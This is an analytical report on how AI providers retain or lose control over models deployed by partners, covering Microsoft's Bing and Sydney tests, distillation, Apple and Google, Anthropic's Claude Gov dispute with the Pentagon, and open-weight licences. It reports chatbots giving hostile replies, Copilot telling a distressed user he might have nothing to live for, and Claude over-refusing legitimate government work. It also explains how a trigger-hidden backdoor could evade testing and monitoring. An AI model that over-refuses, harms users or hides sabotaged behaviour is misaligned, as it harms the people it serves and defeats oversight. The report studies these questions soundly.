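OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint process for deciding whether a model was ready for release. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and any model that crossed one had to go to their joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release or its use in a product. Teams from both companies documented for the board the risks they had found and how they had tested and reduced them. Microsoft said the companies had established the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

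Microsoft then reviewed the model again by itself, testing it inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. This was sensible because a model that is acceptable in a chatbot may cause new problems in a search engine that reads web pages. But it also meant that Microsoft alone made the final safety decision about its products.

The board gave OpenAI a say over Microsoft's releases that the licence summaries do not mention. But it could only work if the companies brought a model to the board before the public used that model. Microsoft's description of the board does not explain what happened if the two companies disagreed.

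### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot called Sydney with some Bing users in India. On 23 November, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to those that users elsewhere reported three months later. Semafor notes that Microsoft did not at first reveal the test, although transparency is one of the company's principles for responsible AI.

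When Digital Trends asked about the test in 2023, Microsoft said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models". Microsoft had begun testing the feature more than a year before, it said, and what it learned had helped it develop the new Bing.

The dispute over the safety board came later, in June 2024, when The New York Times published a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He then corrected himself, saying that further investigation had found a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it afterwards.

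Microsoft's corrected account supports the central allegation that a partner gave the public access to an unreleased model before the joint review. It does not show that this model wrote the replies Gupta saw. If the trial only mixed in some results from the early GPT-4, an older model may have written those replies.

The test also became part of the case against Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023 and soon reinstated. Windows Central repeats a report that Altman could have told the directors about the test but did not, and adds that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. If Altman knew about the test and did not tell them, Microsoft was not the only reason the directors lacked the information.

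Jurors in Musk's case heard from two of those former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley (Fortune, 2026). In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). If she is right, the board's early approvals may not have meant much. A review before the Indian trial could have missed the problem, much as OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o in its own tests.

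*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sworn video testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, about a case separate from the Indian test. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Her testimony suggests that OpenAI may have been as willing as its partner to avoid a review.

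### Bing's launch in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing in February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, so these users had access to the model before OpenAI released it to its own users in March.

Microsoft says that before the launch it worked with OpenAI to find the model's weaknesses by attacking it, then ran many rounds of similar tests on Bing itself. Some testers posed as ordinary users instead of attackers. Microsoft also added filters, wrote standing instructions for the model and linked answers to their sources.

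Despite these measures, Bing still gave some disturbing replies, especially in long conversations. Microsoft soon limited each chat to five turns, as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months* reports. In a blog post on 15 February, Microsoft said that people were using Bing for "social entertainment", a use it had not fully envisioned. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* points out that similar complaints from the Indian test had been online since November.

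IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relays a report that OpenAI warned Microsoft before the launch and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The account is second-hand, and it is complicated by Microsoft's statement that the companies' joint board reviewed GPT-4. But a provider could approve a model in general and still think a particular product needed more work. OpenAI could then advise Microsoft to wait, but Microsoft owned Bing and decided when to launch it.

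The five-turn limit shows the advantage of this arrangement. Microsoft could see that the trouble grew with the length of the conversation and impose a simple rule within days, without needing OpenAI to retrain the model. The limit also made Bing less useful for harmless long conversations, and Microsoft later changed it.

As with Bing, Microsoft could respond to a problem with Copilot in 2024 without waiting for its supplier. Colin Fraser had asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". It first encouraged him to live, but then told him that he might have nothing to live for. Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters and blamed prompts written to get around its safety systems. Fortune (2024) reports that Fraser denied using any trick.

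A strong partner may also be stricter than a provider. Microsoft turned on its own filters by default for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, when customers ran it on Azure. Anyone who downloaded the model would have received only what Meta supplied with it. Microsoft could add these filters because it had the right to set its own safeguards, which had also allowed it to let the public use an unreviewed model in another case.

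### How distillation works

Apple's arrangement with Google involves distillation. The model that supplies the outputs for training is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. A basic version has four steps:

1. The student's developer collects a large number of prompts, such as questions, documents to summarise or tasks for an assistant.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
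3. It removes answers that are wrong, badly written or unsuitable for its product.
4. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to produce the remaining answers.

The student can learn more if the teacher's owner also supplies the probabilities behind each answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly, it works with pieces of words.) Suppose a teacher has to complete the sentence "Take an umbrella because it will" and gives "rain" a probability of 0.7, "pour" 0.2 and "drizzle" 0.1. The student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A common measure of the mismatch is

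$$L=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* is the student's. The student scores about 0.99. If it copied the teacher's probabilities exactly, it would score 0.80, the lowest possible value. Training moves the student towards that value over very many examples. The student learns that "rain" is the best answer and that "pour" is a better alternative than "drizzle".

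A student model can be much smaller than its teacher and still do well on the kinds of tasks in its training examples. That is useful for a phone, which has far less memory and power than a data centre. The student doesn't need a copy of the teacher's weights, and it may have a completely different internal design.

The student learns safety behaviour only to the extent that it appears in the examples. If a million prompts are about calendars, messages and travel, the examples may contain few refusals. If the developer removes refusals in step 3 because they look like failed answers, the examples contain none. The teacher's runtime filters may affect which answers the developer receives, but the student does not inherit the filters. The developer therefore has to train and test the student's safety behaviour separately, and further fine-tuning may change that behaviour again.

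Providers usually forbid customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor partly because Musk had admitted that xAI broke such a rule. But a provider can also sell permission to do this, in which case distillation works as a kind of licence under which the partner pays to train its own model on the outputs.

### Two descriptions of Apple's models

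Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. Those models were to support a more personal version of Siri later that year. The companies said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests that a device cannot handle alone.

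"Based on" could describe several arrangements. Apple says in its technical account that it refined its models using outputs from Gemini, which would mean that the model answering Siri's users is Apple's own. Some press reports instead describe a custom Gemini model running on Google's cloud, which would make Apple more like an ordinary customer of a hosted model.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Google could have built a custom Gemini model for Apple and run it on Google's cloud to produce the training examples. Apple could also use its own models for most requests and a custom Gemini for the hardest ones. A report that Siri uses Google's cloud does not show that Google is the host, because Apple might rent Google's computers and run its own model on them. Apple would still be the host, just as OpenAI is when it rents servers.

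Apple's account is better evidence of how it trained its models than outside reporting, because Apple did the training and reporters mostly rely on unnamed sources. But Apple has a commercial reason to present Siri as its own achievement. A description of training alone also does not show which company's model answers each request, and Google's control depends heavily on that.

| Power | If Apple runs its own distilled model | If Google runs a custom Gemini for Siri |
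|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Google may see the prompts Apple used for training, but not Siri's requests | Google receives the requests, though the contract or Apple's design may limit what it can read or keep |
| Setting safeguards | Google influences only the answers Apple learns from | Google sets the trained behaviour and can add filters if the contract allows |
| Changing the version | Google can update Gemini, but Siri changes only when Apple updates its model | Google can replace the model, subject to the contract |
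| Withdrawing access | Google can refuse to supply more outputs, but Apple's existing model keeps working | Google can stop answering requests |
| Enforcing the terms | Google needs Apple's cooperation or a court | Google can also threaten to withdraw the service |

### What Google keeps if Apple's account is right

If Siri runs only on models that Apple trains, names and updates, Apple is an integrated provider and Google is a supplier. Google could not directly use the first four powers over Siri. It could still enforce the contract and stop helping Apple with the next model.

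That second threat could matter a great deal, because Apple might need outputs from a newer Gemini to keep up if competitors' assistants improved quickly. But Google could not use it to deal with an urgent fault. Apple's current model would keep answering questions, and its users might not notice for months that new outputs had stopped.

Suppose Google discovers that Gemini gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines. It can correct Gemini and add a filter to its own service. Apple's model may have learned the same mistake, or Apple may have removed the examples containing it before training. Google cannot tell which from its own logs. It would have to warn Apple, which would test its model, correct it and decide how to deliver the correction.

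Apple could quickly replace a model on its own servers. A faulty model on people's iPhones might take longer to correct, especially if the replacement came with a full iOS update, which many owners are slow to install. Apple could add a filter in the meantime if it had a way to send one separately from the update.

Apple may also want Siri to behave differently from Gemini. Apple might have Siri refuse some medical questions that Google's own app answers, because many people use Siri by voice and cannot easily check a source. Or Apple might decide that Gemini refuses too much and train its model to be more helpful. If the contract doesn't cover these choices, Google has no right to make them for Apple, just as Apple has no right to set the rules for Gemini.

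Google could have negotiated some protection, such as requiring Apple to pass certain safety tests, report serious faults or delete models trained on Gemini's outputs if Apple broke the agreement. To enforce a deletion clause, Google would need to know which models had learned from those outputs, either directly or through earlier models. Even after deletion, Apple's engineers would still know which training methods had worked.

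OpenAI will have a similar problem when Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, unless the companies extend it. The contract may require Microsoft to stop using OpenAI's weights, and a court could order it to delete its copies. But OpenAI cannot take back the experience Microsoft will have gained from years of running, testing and correcting these models in its own products. Since October 2025 the agreement has allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and Nadella testified that he wanted Microsoft to build its own knowledge while it relied on OpenAI.

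## Claude in Pentagon systems

Microsoft's and Apple's contracts with OpenAI and Google are secret, so outsiders must guess at much of what the two providers can still do inside those products. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, produced better evidence. The department claimed that Anthropic could sabotage Claude on military networks. Anthropic sued in March 2026 and submitted sworn statements about what it could and could not do to a model running there. The government had a strong incentive to dispute this account but offered no evidence against it.

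### What remained of Claude's safeguards

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic made for national security work and supplied through partner companies. The department seemed satisfied at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

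The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and Claude Gov kept a reduced form of them.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and refuse some tasks | Anthropic trains the model and tailors it to national security work |
| Runtime safeguards | Monitors detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
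| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard terms | Fewer restrictions, but still no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

The tailoring mattered because commercial Claude refuses some legitimate government work. In 2025 it refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The usage policy for military customers was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence.

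If an analyst asked Claude Gov to summarise a batch of intercepted messages, the monitor would give the request a risk score, and the model would answer or refuse according to its training. Anthropic would see neither the prompt nor the score. If the messages came from thousands of Americans, the analyst might be breaking the usage policy, but Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it.

Amazon Bedrock also doesn't share prompts with Anthropic, but AWS monitors the Fable models there because Anthropic insists on it. With Claude Gov, presumably only the department or its contractors could look at the risk scores.

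### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Anthropic's part in deploying Claude Gov ended when it handed the model to the department or its main contractor. The court found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model after that. A deployed model is also static, so it does not learn from its users or get worse with age.

Anthropic therefore could not have withdrawn Claude Gov as it withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. If Anthropic had found a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it could have warned the department and asked it to stop using the model, but the department would have decided whether to do so. When the department later decided to remove Claude for its own reasons, it gave its staff 180 days to do it.

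Anthropic could in principle refuse to supply the next model, though this was less certain than with a private customer. During the dispute, the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have let it compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. When it banned Claude instead, it announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months during the changeover.

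The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In a disputed account of a meeting on 4 December 2025, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. But if an officer had gone ahead without calling, the software would not have stopped the operation or alerted Anthropic.

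### How a new version gets approved

To correct Claude Gov, Anthropic had to train a complete replacement, and the new model had to go through several steps before anyone could use it in operations:

1. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a contractor.
2. The cloud companies that will run it and the department carry out security tests and their own evaluations.
3. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers.
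4. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests, but it does not run or supervise the evaluation.
5. The model becomes available for operational use once it has approval.

This gives the customer much more control over which version runs than a ChatGPT user has. The department could have tested an update like the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 and rejected it. But safety fixes also have to wait, so a faulty version keeps running until the department approves and installs its replacement.

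The tests were important to the legal dispute because they could catch a supplier that tried to slip in a harmful change. They could not catch everything, though. Suppose a model refuses a task it should perform on one prompt in 10,000, and testers try 5,000 prompts chosen at random from the work it will do. The chance that they never see the refusal is

$$(1-0.0001)^{5000}\approx 0.61$$

A saboteur could hide bad behaviour even better by making it appear only after an unusual phrase that no tester would think of. So the department had some reason to worry about a model whose workings it could not inspect. But the same worry would apply to any other company's model, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

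### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

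Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them, given how serious a mistake could be. On the surveillance ban, he argued that AI had made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

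The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept.

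Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, winning one case and losing the other.

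### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. The government had justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from this argument and was relying mainly on its loss of trust in Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

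Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, and that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth had used. That law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

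The government's behaviour made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. A few days before calling Anthropic a threat, the government had considered declaring the company essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and press reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

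Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it chose. She objected to the much broader penalties, including the attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated work.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief supporting the government in the other case. His argument is stronger than the one in Michael's memo because it does not depend on anyone at Anthropic wanting to sabotage Claude. However, its strength depends on how much control Anthropic had kept, which was very little inside the department's networks.

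### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

This case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines the risk more broadly, as the chance that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works.

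| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do to the product | Sabotage or "subvert" it | Sabotage or "manipulate" it |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Free speech claim | The government retaliated against criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
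| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but he thought the law depended on what the company did to its product, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision because the two laws are worded differently.

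The wording doesn't fully reconcile the two rulings, because the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and only one found retaliation. This may be partly because Lin was reviewing a wider set of actions, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### How strong the evidence of interference was

The majority pointed to cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. These involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). They look more like ordinary over-refusal, in which a model mistakes legitimate work for something harmful, and none sounds like autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid over-refusal, and Herbert Smith Freehills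 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved these problems.

A commander might still worry about when Claude will next refuse a task. As the D.C. Circuit explains, Anthropic trains Claude partly to refuse specific tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and partly to follow broad principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Testers can check a list of forbidden tasks fairly easily, but predicting how a model will apply a broad principle to a situation nobody has tried is much harder.

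Katsas made a similar point when the judges heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes him saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That is true of every large language model, so it does not explain why the department should exclude Anthropic in particular.

The appeals court majority also relied on a disagreement over an overseas military operation, which press reports submitted by Anthropic identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The majority treated the episode as a dispute about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude, which left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had only made a comment to a software supplier, the record did not show what the executive's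 concern was, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. In either account, nobody at Anthropic could have stopped Claude during the operation.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that by this stage the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. This is weak evidence that Anthropic could change a running model, because an update would do nothing until the department had tested and installed it. It is more persuasive as evidence of dependence. If the department built its systems around Claude, it would eventually need newer versions, and only Anthropic could decide what to train into them. The department could reject a version that refused too much, but it would then have to keep the old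 one or change supplier.

### What counts as manipulation

Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile conduct because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and so should have a similar meaning. The majority disagreed because "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

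The list can support either reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which may mean that it did not require malice for the others. But if any deliberate change to how a product works counts as manipulation, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the law described a different kind of threat. PJ Media reports that Henderson also thought the majority had stretched the word too far, but its article quotes a report that mistakenly credits her with the majority opinion.

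The broad reading would cover far more companies than Anthropic, because every major AI provider trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in Katsas's sense. The law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier only after finding that doing so is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, even though Anthropic had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Hegseth could argue that switching would not have removed the whole risk, because contractors could still have used Claude in work for the department, which the designation prevents.

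National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. This risk gives providers a reason to remove refusals from their government models, including refusals that prevent serious mistakes. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

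Anthropic filed that petition on 13 October, asking all the court's active judges to reconsider the decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, describes a brief in which Thayer's institute opposes the request and cites Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

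In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The California case may not be over either, since related proceedings in another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, were still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

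### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the department was breaking with Anthropic. Under the agreement, OpenAI reportedly keeps its models in the cloud, with its own safeguards and staff who hold security clearances. This would let OpenAI do several things that Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. It could filter out requests as they arrived, have cleared staff investigate suspicious use, and perhaps replace a faulty model without handing over a new copy.

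In an internal memo that the news site The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about the issues. He was writing to his own employees about a rival that had just won a deal his company had lost, so the memo is poor evidence of what the agreement contains. But he had negotiated for months with the same officials and knew what they had been unwilling to accept.

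Whether he was right depends mostly on what happens when a safeguard blocks something lawful. A filter that the department can have switched off does little to restrict it, but if OpenAI can refuse to switch it off, the company has kept the kind of veto that Hegseth said no supplier would ever hold. The cleared staff could help OpenAI enforce its terms only if they saw enough of the traffic to recognise a breach and could tell the company about it, and secrecy rules might prevent both.

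The comparison also undermines the department's original complaint. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no means of doing so. A provider that runs its own safeguards around a cloud model could come much closer, because a badly adjusted filter could suddenly start blocking legitimate requests. Such a filter would presumably also count as manipulation under the majority's reading of the law. The department may have trusted OpenAI more or negotiated terms that rule this out, but its choice of supplier suggests that technical control was not its main concern.

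Some of OpenAI's employees supported Anthropic in court. They joined colleagues from Google in filing a brief on its side, in a personal capacity.

### Why training could not replace the contract

Anthropic could not monitor, update or withdraw Claude inside the department's network. Claude's trained behaviour was part of its weights, so it kept working there without Anthropic's help. It might therefore seem that Anthropic should have relied on training from the start and taught Claude Gov to refuse the two uses it would not allow.

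Training is badly suited to enforcing these particular bans, because a model has only the request and whatever the surrounding software provides. A request to find a military vehicle in a set of drone images may be identical whether an officer will review Claude's answer or a weapon will automatically fire at the vehicle. Similarly, a list of phone numbers to compare with travel records may belong to foreign suspects or to Americans who attended a protest.

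If Anthropic trained the model to refuse all such requests, it would refuse a lot of work that the policy allowed, and the department's complaint about unreliability would be justified. If Anthropic instead trained it to refuse only requests that revealed a forbidden purpose, users could bypass the ban, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving the purpose out.

A contract can distinguish between these cases because it can refer to what people do with the answer. But Anthropic needed to know what they did with it, and only people working for the department or its contractors could tell the company.

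## Open-weight licences and their enforcement

Anthropic knew who had Claude Gov and had agreed terms with those customers, but the provider of an open-weight model may never learn who is running it. The provider publishes the weights with a licence that sets out who may use, copy and change them, and hopes that people follow it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the prompts or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless users send them to Meta or publish them.

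### What the licences require

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets most people use, copy and modify the Llama 4 models for free, including in commercial products. But a company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million users in the month before the models came out, and Meta can refuse. Llama 2's 2023 licence had the same limit, which Fortune (2023) described as a move to lock out rivals.

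The Llama 4 licence counts users only at the release date, so a start-up that grew past the limit of 700 million users later could keep using Llama 4. *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026), a blog post for software teams, overstates the limit by warning that the licence expires automatically once a company passes it.

Meta also requires anyone who distributes a product containing Llama to display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses Llama to make another model and then distributes it to start that model's name with "Llama". The naming rule applies even if the new model contains none of Llama's weights and was only trained on Llama's outputs. The earlier licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were stricter and prohibited using those models' outputs to train other models.

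Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forms part of the licence, bans activities such as spam, impersonation and fake reviews. It also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. According to Meta's FAQ, a US company may sell a product built on one of these models in France, and its employees in France may work on it, but a French company may not build the same product. Those employees also may not use the model for their own projects.

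Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover versions of its open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4, reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. Google has no obvious way to restrict a copy on a private computer, because the model runs without connecting to Google. The clause could matter more when a company offers Gemma as an online service, because Google could ask the host to cut off a customer.

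Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* lists the banned uses, and Google reserves the right to update it. A use that was allowed when someone downloaded Gemma could therefore become a breach later.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes the software on must include the licence, keep certain notices and say which files they changed. Under its terms, the copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable.

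Meta also chose the Apache 2.0 licence for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from its Muse models. It released the model on 10 August 2026, according to *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for publishing and downloading open-weight models. Llama 4's terms would have barred European companies from using Muse Glimmer because it handles images. Apache 2.0 allows them and Meta's largest rivals to use it.

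| | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Meta's list | Google's list, which may change | None in the licence |
| Who needs special permission | Companies above 700 million users | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU-based users | No rights to multimodal models | Same terms as others | Same terms as others |
| Names of new models | Must start with "Llama" | No such rule | No such rule |
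| After a breach | Meta may end the licence and require deletion | Google may end the licence and require deletion, including of derivatives | The licence has no general deletion clause |

According to Verdict, Meta says it assessed Muse Glimmer for open-weight release before publishing it. A pre-release assessment matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because Meta can't add a filter to other people's copies if it later finds a problem.

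### How restrictions pass to derivatives

A derivative is a model that someone makes from another model, for example by fine-tuning it. Licences like Gemma's try to make the same restrictions apply to every derivative, however many people have handled it. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes Gemma to answer gardening questions:

1. The developer publishes the new model. It has to attach Google's terms, mark the files it changed and put Google's use restrictions into its own licence as an enforceable provision.
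2. A company builds the gardening model into an app and runs it on its own servers. Google counts this as distribution too, so the company must include the restrictions in the terms its customers accept.
3. A customer trains a new model on the app's answers so that it will perform like Gemma. Google's definition of a derivative includes models made by distillation, so the customer has to pass on the restrictions if it shares the new model.

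Google claims no rights over the answers themselves. A customer could print them in a gardening book without attaching Google's terms.

Someone in the chain may forget a step or ignore it. If 80% of developers pass on the terms correctly, independently of one another, the terms survive four steps only 41% of the time:

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Real developers seem to do much worse than 80%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, found that 95.8% of models lacked the required licence text. Of the applications built on models with complete licence information, only 5.75% kept a compliant notice. These conditions are among the easiest to meet, since developers only have to copy some text. The audit did not measure how many developers used a model for something its licence prohibits.

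Some developers also publish models under licences written for open-source software or for free content such as text and images. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch as one of three kinds of noncompliance. The others are inconsistent use of "copyleft" terms, which require derivatives to keep the original licence, and conflicts between licences. A conflict can arise when a developer merges two models whose licences make incompatible demands. Merges make up about 4% of the links between models that the researchers mapped on Hugging Face, and fine-tuning accounts for half.

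A provider can itself create confusion about the rules for using its models. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that Alibaba published most of these under Apache 2.0 and had a separate usage policy that neither the licence nor the models' description pages mentioned. A developer could therefore read everything that came with a model without learning that the policy existed.

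Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 would often override such a policy anyway, because it grants broad rights without conditions on use and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. On this view, Alibaba had already permitted what its policy tried to prohibit.

### How common use restrictions are

Only a small share of published models have licences that restrict their use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face and found licences on almost 650,000. It reports that 12.1% had licences with behavioural-use clauses, which ban particular uses, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. These percentages must refer to the models with a licence, because only about 38% of all the models had one. Behavioural-use clauses therefore covered fewer than 5% of the models on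 the site.

Most of the other models had no licence. A year later, the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) put the share without one at almost 70%. Under copyright law, a missing licence normally means nobody has permission to copy the work. But if copyright does not protect weights, anyone may use them.

The most popular models are better documented. Of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied, 85% had an explicit licence and 21.2% had a usage policy. Among these models, how much a provider wrote about safety and governance depended mostly on which company had made the model, and popularity did not predict it.

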